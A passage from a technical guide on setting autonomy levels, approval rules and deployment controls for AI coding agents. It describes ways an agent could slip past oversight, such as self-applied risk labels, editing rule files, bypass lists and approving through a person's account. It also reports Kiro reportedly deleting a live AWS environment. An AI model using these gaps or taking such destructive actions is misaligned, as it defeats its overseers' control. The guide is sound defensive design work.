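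This gives agents less autonomy than it may appear to. In the same document, PyTorch states that it does not accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository, and that people who use AI in place of their own typing should read every line. Under those norms, the maintainer reads the code first, and the AI reviewer replaces the second reader. The arrangement depends on how carefully maintainers read the code, because GreenLight's approval doesn't establish that they looked at what the agent wrote.

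PyTorch also proposed a waiting period for changes to a code owner's area. If the owner doesn't respond in time, the change goes through normal review. At Meta, a bot's change merges after a delay if nobody objects. PyTorch's plan is safer when the owner is away, but it needs another reviewer.

### Results from smaller companies

Customer.io, which makes customer messaging software, lets an AI system approve more than 60% of its pull requests. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that there were more than 500 AI-approved pull requests over three months and no production incidents. The median time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes.

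The system first measures how complex a change is, then raises the assessment if the change touches a risky area such as permissions. It takes tests and other safeguards into account only after that. Good tests can increase its confidence in a complex change, but they can't get the change classified as simple. In one case, the system detected that a background job would send customers' names and email addresses to an outside service along with the three fields the job needed. It escalated the code to a person even though the tests had passed.

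Five hundred merges without an incident are weak evidence of a low incident rate, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If the changes had been as risky as the average change in Meta's 2023 data, where 1 in 600 caused an incident, Customer.io would still have had a 43% chance of seeing none. Bates does not report how many of the approved changes developers reverted, which would have been a more sensitive measure.

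Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents, published its rule for low-risk changes in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026). A change counts as low-risk if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and does not touch database migrations, login and permission logic, audit logging and monitoring, infrastructure and test configuration, or the definitions of messages that services exchange. An AI agent approves a change that meets every condition, unless it finds something a person should look at. A person then merges the approved change. Merging therefore stays at level 2, even though the person who merges the change may not have read the code.

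Stark compares the four weeks before the policy with the four weeks after, using only pull requests written by people. The median time to first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and merged pull requests rose from 1,316 to 4,149. Engineers also began splitting their work into smaller pull requests, so output probably rose less than the number of merges. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time.

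Stark gives no revert or incident rate. With three times as many merges, the number of bad ones would also triple if each change were as risky as before. Smaller changes may each carry less risk, but the account has no data on that.

Figures Anthropic has published for its Claude Code team raise the same issue. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), the team's merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that developers reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the revert share fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Automated review was only part of the team's process, so the figures don't isolate the effect of merging without a human reviewer.

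The next table compares the accounts that describe a specific approval policy.

| Account | Changes without a prior human review | Reported failures | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, on Meta | 331,720 merged by RADAR | One third of other changes' revert rate, one fiftieth of their incident rate | RADAR selected safer changes |
| Vercel | 671 | No reverts | Authors chose whether to ask for review |
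| Bates, on Customer.io | More than 500 | No incidents | Too few changes to detect a low rate |
| Stark, on Ona | Not stated | Not stated | No safety outcome |

All four companies describe systems their own staff built, and Vercel and Ona also sell tools for coding agents. A company whose trial went badly has less reason to write about it.

Some accounts also cite evidence that doesn't show what happens when changes skip human review. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites results from Intercom, a customer-service software company, where developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not by whether a person reviewed them. Intercom also points out that a person had approved every change that caused its past outages. If people approved every change at the time, this would have been true regardless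 of how good their reviews were.

### When to raise a level

The shop keeps payment changes at level 3. Suppose an agent often updates the text of payment error messages, and the team wants to let it merge those changes at level 4. The team should consider them separately from other payment changes, because a good record with error messages is little evidence of how the agent handles refunds.

The safest way to gather evidence about a new rule is to run it without letting it approve anything. For each change the agent proposes, the system logs whether the rule would have allowed the merge, and a person reviews the change as usual. Vercel did this in its first phase. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic advises most customers of Claude Approvals, its automatic approval agent, to start in an observe-only mode.

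During this period, the team should count as failures not only reverts and incidents but also every change that the rule would have allowed and a reviewer had to correct. If a reviewer finds a fault and the agent fixes it before the merge, the merged change looks clean, but at level 4 the fault would have been merged. The count is reliable only if reviewers read these changes properly.

The team should choose the highest failure rate it can accept, r, before it looks at the results. It then needs about 3/r changes without a failure. For typing mistakes in error messages, it might accept 1%, which takes 300 changes. For changes that could stop customers from paying, it might want 0.1%, which takes 3,000. If the shop's agent makes only 10 such changes a week, reaching 3,000 would take almost six years. The team should therefore either keep those changes at level 3 or find a safeguard that doesn't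 depend on a long record.

The team could raise the autonomy level and set a low daily cap on unreviewed changes. It would still know little about the failure rate, but the cap would limit how many changes could go wrong before somebody noticed. This makes sense only if each failure does little damage and is easy to undo. A cap of five a day wouldn't help much if one bad payment change could cost more than a year of reviews.

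After raising the level, the team should keep sending a random sample of changes to a reviewer, such as one in 20. At that rate, a team with 200 automatic merges a week would review only about 10. Random selection avoids the problem in Vercel's data, where authors decided which changes got a review. The sample also shows whether reviewers still find faults that the automatic checks miss.

### What should lower a level at once

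Raising an autonomy level takes a long record, but one event can be enough to lower it. Meta disqualifies a runbook that has caused an incident in the past 60 days, however many good changes it made before. Lowering the level promptly may prevent another incident, and if the reduction turns out to be a mistake, the result is some extra reviewing.

The shop should return the agent to level 3 immediately if any of these happens:

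- An automatically merged change causes an incident.
- The rule allows a change that the team had meant a person to approve.
- A check that the rule depends on stops working.
- Someone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools.

The last condition applies even if nothing has gone wrong, because the existing record covers only the old version. Ona treats replacing the AI model as a material change to the approval policy, according to Stark, and its head of product design and engineering must approve changes to the reviewing agent's prompt. A team could shorten the new trial by running the updated agent on past tasks with known outcomes, but this would not replace a record of new changes.

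Reverts need a different rule, because a few will occur even when everything works as planned. If the shop accepts a revert rate of 0.1% and makes 1,000 automatic merges in a quarter, it should expect one revert. If it lowered the level after every revert, it would do so in most quarters even though the rate was still acceptable. If it waited for four reverts in a quarter, a false alarm would happen in only about 2% of quarters. If the true rate rose to 0.5%, the shop would see at least four reverts in about 73% of quarters.

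A quarter is a long time to wait, so the team should also watch shorter periods and track reverts as a share of merges. Four reverts in one afternoon would be a reason to stop immediately. The limit should apply to each class of change, because an average over the whole repository can hide a problem in one part.

Lowering an agent's autonomy level stops further automatic merges but leaves the earlier ones in the product. If the agent's new model has been making the same mistake for a week, the team needs a list of everything the agent has merged since the model update so people can check those changes.

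## Limits on what an agent may deploy

If an agent has been merging the same mistake for a week, the team has to find those merges and undo their effects. How hard the effects are to undo depends on what each change did once it was live.

Suppose the shop's agent corrects the delivery times on a help page. If the new times are wrong, the team can redeploy the old page within minutes, though some customers may already have read the wrong times. Now suppose the agent writes a database migration, a script that changes the structure or contents of stored data, to delete a column of delivery instructions that the agent has classified as unused. Reverting the script brings back an empty column. The shop could restore last night's backup, but it would lose every order placed since then unless somebody copied only the missing column from the backup.

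Both changes could be a few lines long, target main and pass every test. A deployment rule therefore needs attributes of its own.

| Attribute | Correction to a help page | Migration that deletes a column |
|---|---|---|
| Target environment | Production, the live service | Production |
| Reversibility | Minutes, by deploying the old text | Only from a backup |
| Share of users affected | Can start with a few visitors | Everyone, because all users share the database |
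| Time window | Any hour | When someone who can restore the data is at work |
| Data or infrastructure changed | Neither | Data |

The autonomy level can differ by environment. The same migration does little harm in staging if the data there is a disposable copy, so the shop might let the agent run it there at level 4 but require approval in production.

A team can often arrange a migration so that only the last step is irreversible. To replace a column, the agent adds a new one, makes the program write to both, copies the old data across and switches the program to reading from the new column. Weeks later, it deletes the old column. The shop could let the agent do every step except the deletion on its own.

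### From approval to rollback

A named reviewer can hold a deployment before it reaches customers. GitHub lets a team set this up for a chosen environment. The reviewer decides whether the release should go live now. A release may contain dozens of merged changes, so the reviewer can't realistically reread all the code. They can check whether a sale is in progress, whether anyone is available to fix a fault and whether the team has rehearsed any migration.

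The team can then release the new version to a small share of traffic, which engineers call a canary release. A person chooses the share, the users and the length of the trial in advance. Suppose the shop handles 2,000 payments an hour, of which 2% normally fail, and the new 10-second limit raises the failure rate to 10% at busy hours. A full release would cause 160 extra failed payments each busy hour, while a release to 5% of traffic would cause eight.

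An automatic stop ends the trial if an indicator crosses a set limit. The shop might stop the release if at least seven of the first 100 payments fail. With these invented rates, the rule would catch the faulty setting 88% of the time and stop a harmless release 0.4% of the time. People choose the indicators and limits, but nobody has to be watching when the trial stops.

The stop works only for faults that the indicators measure. If a change to the price-rounding function overcharges customers by a cent, the payments still succeed and the release continues. The time window also matters, because on a quiet morning the banks may answer in three seconds. The trial would then pass, and the fault would appear only at the evening peak.

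After a release is stopped, software can roll it back automatically, but a person may need to decide whether that is safe. If the new version has saved orders in a format the old version can't read, rolling back could cause a second fault, and the team may do better to release a fix.

A rough formula shows which part of the loss each control reduces:

loss = s × x × (t₁ + t₂) + D

Here s is the share of users on the new version, x is the loss per hour if everyone uses it, t₁ is the time until the fault is noticed, t₂ is the time needed to undo it, and D is permanent damage. If the shop releases the payment change to everyone, notices the fault after two hours and rolls back in 15 minutes, it loses 160 × 2.25 = 360 payments. If it releases the change to 5% of traffic, notices the fault after one hour and rolls back in the same 15 minutes, it loses 0.05 × 160 × 1.25 = 10 payments.

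For the column deletion, most of the loss is D. A canary release doesn't reduce it, because the script changes the database that everyone shares, and the data is gone before an automatic stop or rollback starts. Of these four controls, only prior approval can prevent the loss. For the help page, the team can rely on fast recovery instead.

### Switching features on and off

A feature flag is a setting that turns deployed code on or off for chosen users, so a team can deploy code before releasing it. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the Claude Code team at Anthropic usually puts new behaviour behind a flag and lets employees use it first. The public release then goes to a "latest" channel before a "stable" one. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can switch off a flag or revert a broken build.

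The flags also affect how much review a change gets before it merges. A summary of the same post in the Japanese trade publication @IT, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, lists flag-controlled additions among the low-risk changes that need no human approval if the automated reviews pass. Ordinary product changes need one human approval, and the riskiest code needs two. Exempting flag-controlled additions makes sense if the flag controls everything the change does. A change that adds a hidden button and edits a shared function would still alter the product with the flag off.

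Anthropic engineers added nearly 200 flags during a two-week effort to speed up the claude.ai website and desktop app, and removed more than half of them by the end. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the fixes and watched each deployment, while people approved every change. The engineers released the riskiest changes to employees first. The team says none of the more than 3,000 changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback. Because people approved them all, this result doesn't show whether an agent could safely deploy changes alone.

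Flags give an agent another way to release code. If it can edit the flag settings, it can turn on an unfinished checkout page for every customer without opening a pull request. The shop should therefore give production flag changes their own autonomy level. It might let the agent turn flags off on its own but require approval to turn them on.

### Agents with direct access to infrastructure

Branch protection works because GitHub carries out the merge and can refuse it. But if an agent has credentials for the shop's cloud provider, it can run a command that deletes a server without sending GitHub any request. Even a strict rule on main can't prevent this.

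The cloud provider has to enforce the limit by checking the permissions of the account that sends the command. The shop could give production credentials only to its deployment workflow and let the agent request a run. The agent's own account could read production logs but not change or delete anything. The workflow file would then need a code owner, because otherwise the agent could edit it to run the same deletion.

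### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, involved an engineer using Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

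Amazon disputed this account in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

| Point | Financial Times report | Amazon's account |
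|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and re-create an environment | A misconfigured role |
| Extent | An AWS outage | One service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Other incidents | At least one more involving AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

Cost Explorer helps customers track their cloud spending. Amazon said that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that computing, storage and database services kept working.

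Both explanations could be true, since excessive permissions could have made the deletion possible and Kiro could still have chosen it. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common. But even if any tool could have used those permissions, an engineer working by hand might not have deleted a live environment to solve the problem. Settling that would require a record of what Kiro proposed and what the engineer approved.

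If the report of the deletion is accurate, a merge rule would probably not have prevented it, because Kiro acted on a running environment. Narrower permissions would have prevented it, whether the deletion was the agent's idea or the engineer's.

Amazon says its safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which it describes as a condition on access, not as a special rule for AI-assisted changes. Whether this would prevent a similar mistake depends on what the approval covers. A colleague asked to approve one specific command can object to the deletion, but if they approve an afternoon of access, the agent could still run a command that neither person expected.

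### Testing after the merge at Anthropic

The usual deployment controls start from a main branch whose code has passed its tests, which is hard to maintain when merges are very frequent. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that merges into the company's monorepo, a single repository shared by many projects, rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 as of September. The higher figure may be a peak. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a maximum of 30,401 on 9 September.

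Many teams use a merge queue, which tests changes against the latest main before they merge. This prevents two changes that each pass alone from breaking the product together. But if a test run takes 10 minutes and the queue performs one run at a time, it can complete only 144 runs a day. Each run would have to cover about 17 changes at 2,500 merges a day, and about 208 at 30,000. If each change had an independent 0.5% chance of breaking the tests, a group of 17 would pass about 92% of the time and a group of 208 only about 35%. A queue can test several groups in parallel, but each test then relies on a prediction of which earlier groups will pass.

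Anthropic found that a queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work when thousands of changes merge in parallel, according to @IT's summary of the post, *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*. Anthropic now focuses on automated testing between merge and deployment, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. According to Wang, the Claude Code team has a separate repository and still reruns its checks on the latest main before each merge.

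When the main tests run after the merge, a commit can be on main before it has been tested with the other changes there. A workflow that deploys every new commit could then send untested code to customers. The firm limit therefore has to apply between main and production. It should allow a revision to be deployed only if the tests have passed on that revision, with all the merged changes in it, and not just on the original pull request.

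Human review of sensitive code shouldn't wait until deployment. If 1% of changes touched payments, a release of 208 changes would have an 88% chance of containing at least one. A rule that sent every such release to a person would stop most releases of that size, and the reviewer would have to find the payment code among hundreds of unrelated edits. It would be better to have the payments team approve its changes before the merge and use the deployment rule for test results, timing and the size of the rollout.

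Anthropic also keeps people involved in merges. Its internal agent merges more than half of the company's code, but engineers are responsible for final approval, according to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. @IT reports that the engineers who built the new source control system review the intent of each change instead of reading every line. Reviewing intent may catch a change nobody should make, but it relies largely on tests to catch mistakes in the code, so a release without a good test suite would be poorly protected.

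In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou argues against merging first and testing later. He is responding to Steve Yegge, a programmer who runs about forty agents on an online game with a half-hour build. Yegge merges 120 to 150 commits at once and sends agents to repair whatever breaks. Danjou, who sells merge queues, accepts that testing one change at a time is too slow. He objects that after a mass merge nobody can easily connect a failed test with the change that caused it, and the agent that had the context for that change has already finished. He would keep the tests before the merge and have the queue return each failure to the agent responsible.

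Keeping a record of each change's author and purpose would reduce this burden, but a broken main branch also delays deployment. If the rule allows only revisions that have passed their tests, an urgent payment fix has to wait until a fault in somebody else's change is resolved. The shop needs a way to apply the fix to the last working release and test that version separately. It should decide in advance who may use this route, because an agent trying to restore payments quickly might otherwise look for a way around the rule.

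## How misconfigured rules fail

A rule can let a bad change through even if nobody tries to get around it. A team decides on a sensible policy, configures something slightly different, and doesn't notice because most changes get the same result either way.

When information is missing or something breaks, a rule fails closed if it requires a person's approval or refuses the action, and fails open if it lets the action through. If a rule fails closed by mistake, developers complain within hours because they can't merge. A rule that fails open makes merging easier, so nobody complains, and the team has to go looking for rules that are too loose.

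### Missing information read as low risk

If the classifier in Vercel's automatic approval system breaks or returns invalid output, the pull request goes to ordinary human review. Vercel calls this "fail-open", perhaps because a broken classifier doesn't stop people from merging. In the usual sense it fails closed, since a person has to decide. But if the classifier works normally and finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change LOW by default, and software can approve it.

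The team meant to approve safe changes, but the rule approves changes when it finds no evidence of danger. That evidence may be somewhere the rule doesn't check, as with the shop's price-rounding function in the `common` folder.

The team can detect this fault by logging whether the classifier recognised a safe kind of change, such as a new colour, or merely found nothing wrong. A person can then read a sample of the approvals in the second group. The team can fix the fault by adding a third label, "unclear", which sends the change to a person, though some of these reviews will be unnecessary.

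A required test check can also fail open. Suppose one job runs the shop's tests, and a second job reports the result but starts only if the tests succeed. The team makes only the reporting job a required check. If the tests fail, GitHub skips the reporting job, and GitHub warns that a job skipped for this reason might not block merging. A merged pull request with a failed test and a skipped reporting job is a sign of this problem. GitHub's fix is to make the reporting job run every time with the `always()` condition. That job must then fail if the tests did.

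The testing service CircleCI once planned to report skipped jobs to GitHub as successful. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company decided to report nothing instead, so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping the job.

Failing closed can also cause problems by blocking urgent changes. If the risk-scoring service goes down, an urgent payment fix has no score. The shop's rule doesn't block the fix, because a missing score only lowers a change to level 3, where a person can still approve it.

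### Protections that are off until someone turns them on

In a mapping first published in August 2026, Farrag and Saber classified 18 mechanisms on GitHub and in four coding agents. Fifteen of them hold work back until a person or program has checked it. The vendors state the default for only six of these, and Farrag and Saber inferred the other nine defaults from instructions to enable or select a setting. The table gives their results for GitHub.

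| Control | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | Off | Inferred |
| Cancelling approvals when the code changes | Off | Inferred |
| Required review by code owners | Off | Inferred |
| Reviewers for deployments | Off, and administrators can bypass them | Inferred |
| Required checks | Off | Inferred |
| A person's click before workflows run on the Copilot cloud agent's code | On, but a team can turn it off | Stated |

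These defaults can make a repository look better protected than it is. Suppose the shop names its payments team in a code-owners file. GitHub then asks the team to review every payments change, but changes can merge without the team's approval until an administrator turns on required review by code owners. Meanwhile, the team may assume that its approval is required. The shop can detect the fault by searching for merged payments changes that the team never approved.

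GitHub still counts approvals given before the latest commit unless the setting that cancels old approvals is turned on, and this failure is harder to spot. Fluid Attacks' *Github Stale Reviews Not Dismissed* describes an automated check that reads this setting across an organisation's repositories. The check skips any repository where its account lacks administrator permission, so a clean result may cover only some of them.

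A wrong environment name can let a deployment skip review. Suppose a team requires a reviewer for the `production` environment, but an agent writes a workflow that deploys to `prod`. GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment* explains that running such a workflow creates the missing environment, with no protection rules. An unfamiliar name in the list of environments would reveal the mistake. The team can prevent harm by storing its production credentials only as secrets of the protected environment. The new environment would have no secrets, so the workflow couldn't log in to the live servers.

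Defaults can also depend on how someone runs the agent. Farrag and Saber found that Claude Code's block on merging pull requests without human approval is on by default in the terminal for some subscription plans, but off by default in headless runs (those without an interactive screen) and for Enterprise and API-key sessions. A developer could test the block in the terminal, then schedule the same agent to run overnight without it. The team should test the agent in the set-up where it will run, and set the actual limit in branch protection.

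### Automatic merging with nothing to wait for

Dependabot, a GitHub tool, opens pull requests that update the outside code a project depends on. GitHub publishes an example workflow that turns on automatic merging for some of these updates. Automatic merging waits only for conditions that branch protection enforces, so a failed test won't stop the merge if no check is marked as required. A team that copies the workflow probably expects each update to merge only after the tests pass.

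Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Agent Governance*, reproduced the fault in a private test repository with no branch rules and one check that failed on every pull request. GitHub's documented command merged the first pull request in two seconds. Mikhalev then added a ruleset that required the check and opened a second pull request. This time the same command turned on automatic merging, and the pull request stayed unmerged.

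He tested only one version of GitHub's command-line program, but its source code explains the result. The program merges immediately if GitHub rates the pull request "unstable", so it can merge despite a check that hasn't passed. GitHub advises teams to require status checks in a note beneath the example, but someone who copies the workflow may miss it. A coding agent that runs the same command in an unprotected repository would get the same result.

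A list of merged pull requests whose head revision had a failed check would reveal the fault. The simplest repair is to mark the check as required. The requirement has to match the job's name, so renaming the job blocks every merge until somebody updates the rule. Mikhalev maintains more than a hundred repositories with his agents and no human colleagues, so he instead has the merge workflow start when the test run ends. Such a workflow must also check that the tests passed, because failed runs trigger it too.

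### When two rules match

The shop's code-owners file contains these two lines:

```
/payments/    @shop/payments
*.py          @shop/platform
```

The shop added the lower line so that its platform team would also review Python code. But GitHub's *About code owners* says the last matching line takes precedence. The file `payments/timeout.py` matches both lines, so the platform team becomes its only owner, and changes to it no longer need the payments team's review.

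Swapping the lines restores the payments team but removes the platform team from that file. Putting both teams on one line doesn't require both to approve, because approval from any listed owner is enough. To require both, the shop needs a ruleset, which can list files separately for each team.

A line can also lose its effect in other ways:

- If the team's name is wrong, or the team lacks write access, GitHub assigns no owner.
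- If a line lists a path without an owner, anyone with write access can give the required approval, which may include an agent.
- If the capitals differ, as in `/Payments/`, the line doesn't match the folder.
- If the syntax is invalid, GitHub skips the line.

According to an older version of GitHub's *About code owners*, one invalid line used to disable the whole file. GitHub now skips only the invalid line, which does less damage but is easier to miss. It highlights errors when someone views the file, and a program can request the list of errors every day. Neither check reveals lines in the wrong order, since each line is valid by itself. The shop could keep a list of 20 sensitive files with their intended owners and compare it with the actual owners after every edit.

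Other systems settle conflicts differently.

| Rules | What applies when two match |
|---|---|
| GitHub code-owners file | The last matching line |
| GitHub branch protection rules | The rule for the exact branch name, or else the oldest matching pattern |
| GitHub rulesets | All of them, in the strictest version |
| Cedar policies | Any matching prohibition, whatever the permissions allow |

Someone used to code-owners files, where the last matching pattern wins, could easily get branch protection wrong. Suppose an old rule for `release*` requires no approvals, and a team adds a rule for `release-payments*` that requires two. The new rule has no effect because the older pattern takes priority, according to GitHub's *About branch protection rules*. GitHub warns that it can be hard to know which rule will apply. Rulesets avoid the problem because their order doesn't matter.

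GitLab may have used yet another order of precedence. In GitLab's *Wildcard protected branch setting taking more precedence than specific branch protection setting*, a user reports that a wildcard pattern overrode the rule for a named branch and allowed merges without approval. GitLab may have changed this since, so a team that uses GitLab should test this behavior itself.

### Path lists with gaps

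A rule that protects `payments/` can miss files elsewhere that affect payments. For example, `package-lock.json` in the top folder may set the version of the bank's software library, so an agent that updates it can change how payments work without touching `payments/`. Editing a build script can have a similar effect, since the script can determine which code goes into the product.

Lists of safe folders can have gaps too. The example shop's rule allows automatic merges in `docs/`. If the shop builds its help pages with Sphinx, that folder normally contains `conf.py`, a program that runs during every build. The team meant to let an agent correct text, but the rule also lets it merge code that runs on the build server. The team can fix this by allowing automatic merges only for text files in `docs/` and excluding any that contain instructions for agents.

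Moving a folder can break a rule. Suppose a developer moves `payments/` to `services/payments/`. The pattern `/payments/` matches only a folder at the top of the repository, so the moved files lose their owner. GitHub reports no error because the pattern is still valid.

A scheduled job can find both kinds of gap by listing patterns that match no files and files that match no pattern. The shop could drop the leading slash, since `payments/` matches a folder of that name anywhere in the repository. It could also put a general `*` line at the top of the code-owners file, so any file without a more specific line still has an owner. A rule for automatic merging should send build scripts and dependency files to a person unless the team has written a separate rule for them.

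### Size limits that ignore the rest of a series

The shop's limit of 200 changed lines is meant to make sure a person reads any large piece of work. Suppose somebody asks an agent to rewrite the checkout tests in small steps. The agent opens 12 pull requests of 90 lines each, and all of them merge automatically. Together they change 1,080 lines, and nobody has read the new tests that later payment changes will depend on.

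Small pull requests are normally good practice, but a limit on each one can't distinguish them from one large change in many pieces.

A team can find this fault by adding up the lines merged in each folder without human review, and fix it by limiting that total. If the limit is 500 lines, the first five changes of 90 lines each bring the total to 450. The sixth would bring it to 540, so it goes to a person, who should see the combined changes since the last review and not just the latest 90 lines. The total should cover all agents, because several may be working on parts of the same task.

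### Attributes the agent sets itself

Suppose a team lets pull requests merge automatically if they have the label `low-risk`. The team expects a person to have judged the risk, but on GitHub any account with write access can add labels, including an agent's. An agent might copy the label from a similar pull request because that seems to be the project's custom. The rule then depends on the agent's own description of its work.

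A pull request's title and description have the same weakness, and so does the author name on a commit, which is text that the agent's software can set. The number of lines and the list of changed files also depend on the agent, but GitHub calculates them from the actual change, so an agent can't make a 900-line change count as nine lines by describing it differently.

A team can find this fault by checking which accounts can set each of the rule's attributes. GitHub's history of a pull request also shows which account added a label. The team can fix the fault by calculating the attribute from the change itself or accepting it only from a named program. Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes as low-risk. According to Stark, an automated check applies the criteria to every pull request, which removes the temptation to game the system.

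The shop could still let agents add a label such as `needs-human`, as long as the label can only make the rule stricter. A mistaken label would then cause one unnecessary review.

### Rule files the agent may edit

GitHub looks for a code-owners file in `.github/`, then in the root folder, then in `docs/`, and uses the first one it finds. If the shop keeps the file in `docs/`, the rule that lets an agent merge documentation also lets the agent change who must approve changes to payment code.

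For example, someone might ask the documentation agent to update the payments team's name throughout `docs/`. The agent replaces `@shop/payments` in the code-owners file with a name that doesn't exist on GitHub, and the change merges automatically. GitHub uses the old file for that pull request because it reads the version on the target branch. For the next pull request, it reads the new version and finds no valid owner for payments.

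Reading the rules from the target branch keeps the old rules in force only for the pull request that edits them. GitHub advises teams to name an owner for the code-owners file or the whole `.github/` folder. Owning the folder is better because it also protects the workflow files and stops an agent from adding a code-owners file there that would override one in the top folder. According to Farrag and Saber, when a pull request edits an approval policy, Cursor's approval product uses the version on the target branch or, if it can't, requires human review.

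GitHub can also reject any push that changes listed files in private repositories on its Enterprise Cloud plan. This restriction applies to people as well as agents, so the team has to decide who may bypass it. On any plan, the team can set up an alert for merged changes to rule files and check that the owner approved each change.

### Rules so strict that people stop reading

Suppose the shop requires two approvals for each of the 200 changes its agents propose in a week. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, the reviews will take about 67 hours. If the team has only 25 hours, reviewers will have less than four minutes per review on average, and they will probably approve changes without reading them as carefully as the team intended.

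Before Vercel's experiment with optional review for low-risk changes, people approved over half of the pull requests in its main repository without a comment, and 18% within five minutes. A good small change may need little time and no comment, so these figures don't prove that reviewers had stopped reading. After Vercel made review optional for those changes, 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments.

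Reducing reviewers' workload may not stop hasty approvals. Vercel's reviewers had far fewer pull requests to handle after the change, but they still approved 11.9% of high-risk ones too quickly, compared with 12.4% before.

A team can look for this fault by comparing the size of each change with the time before its approval. Several 900-line changes approved within a minute would be a bad sign, as would months without a reviewer asking for a correction. The team can fix the fault by raising low-risk changes to level 4 once they have a good enough record, and using the time saved to review riskier changes, such as those to payments.

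Strict rules also lead people to make overly broad exceptions. Farrag and Saber found that vendors describe 13 of the 15 mechanisms that hold work back as something a customer can turn on, turn off or be allowed to bypass. In their example, a ruleset accepts commits only from certain authors and therefore blocks the Copilot cloud agent. GitHub suggests adding the agent to the ruleset's bypass list, but if the same ruleset requires approvals, the agent may then bypass those too. The shop should put the author restriction in a separate ruleset and exempt the agent only there. It should also review its bypass lists regularly, since an exception can outlast the problem that led to it.

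### How to test a rule

A unit test runs the rule on an invented change and checks the result. The shop could start with the five changes from its earlier example, then add a missing score, an empty list of files, a file moved out of `payments/`, and changes of exactly 200 and 201 lines. Open Policy Agent includes a command that runs such tests for its policies. The shop should run its tests whenever someone edits the rule.

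Unit tests are good at finding mistakes somebody anticipated, such as a rule that checks whether some path is safe instead of every path. They won't find cases nobody imagined, or show that GitHub's real data has a different format from the test's invented example. For a language model, the tests are changes with known labels. Vercel tests its classifier this way before each deployment, and the tests include three attempts to manipulate it through text in the pull request, all of which it must handle correctly.

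The team replays the new rule over old pull requests to see which ones would have merged without a human. This shows how much reviewing the rule would save and may turn up files that the rule's author forgot. The replay must use the version of each pull request that the reviewer first saw, before any corrections.

Replaying 1,000 past changes has a 37% chance of missing a fault that one change in 1,000 exposes. The result also depends on how well people reviewed those changes. Ona spent two weeks looking for pull requests where the human reviewer had only approved the change, and based its policy on the pattern. A faulty change that the reviewer approved without reading would have counted as evidence that such changes are safe.

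**Logging without enforcement.** A GitHub ruleset in "Evaluate" status records actions that would break its rules but doesn't block them, so a team testing a new restriction this way should keep its old rule active. Evaluate is probably not available on every plan, since another edition of the same GitHub page lists only active and disabled rulesets. A trial on live pull requests can find faults that invented examples miss, such as a scoring service that often returns nothing or a check whose name doesn't match.

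Logging can't show how people and agents will respond once the rule takes effect. Ona's engineers began making smaller pull requests after the policy started, so an earlier log would have underestimated how many changes would qualify.

**Formal analysis.** For rules written in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, a team can check all possible requests instead of a sample. Analysis software turns the policies into logical formulas, and a program called a solver searches for a request that violates a stated property. For the shop, the property might be that no agent can merge a payments change without the payments team's approval. The solver either proves this or finds a request that breaks it. It can also compare two versions of a policy and find a request that only the new one allows, which is useful after an edit that was only meant to tidy the rules. It may find a request nobody thought to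 test, such as a merge with an empty list of changed files.

Cedar can still allow a change it should block when information is missing. It refuses a request unless some policy permits it, but it skips any policy that ends in an error. Suppose one policy permits the agent to merge and another forbids it if the risk percentile is above 20. If the score is missing, the second policy ends in an error, so Cedar skips it and allows the merge under the first. Cedar's validator can catch this in advance if the team has declared that the score may be absent.

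A proof covers only the policy and the property that the team wrote down. If another program replaces a missing score with zero before Cedar receives it, the proof remains correct and the change still merges. Code-owners files and branch protection aren't written in Cedar, so the team would need to model them, and that model could contain mistakes.

A team can check the whole arrangement only by trying it on the platform. The fault in Mikhalev's case was in how GitHub's merge command behaved without a required check, so testing a policy by itself would not have found it. A team can set up a disposable repository with the same settings, open a pull request that should not merge, and see whether it does. It should repeat the test after changing the settings or the agent's tools, and occasionally even when it has changed nothing, because the platform's behaviour can change too.

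## Whether a recorded approval came from a human, and what it is worth

Suppose the shop has fixed every fault in its rules, and a payment change can't merge into main until someone on the payments team has approved the head revision. GitHub can check that the approval came from an account on that team, but not whether the account's owner made the decision. Charlie Labs' *repo safety*, a vendor's guide to protecting repositories, states that GitHub cannot distinguish an agent using a person's account from that person.

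If a level 3 agent can use a person's account to give the required approval, it is at level 4 in practice, even though the policy, the branch protection and the log all show level 3.

### The account and the decision-maker

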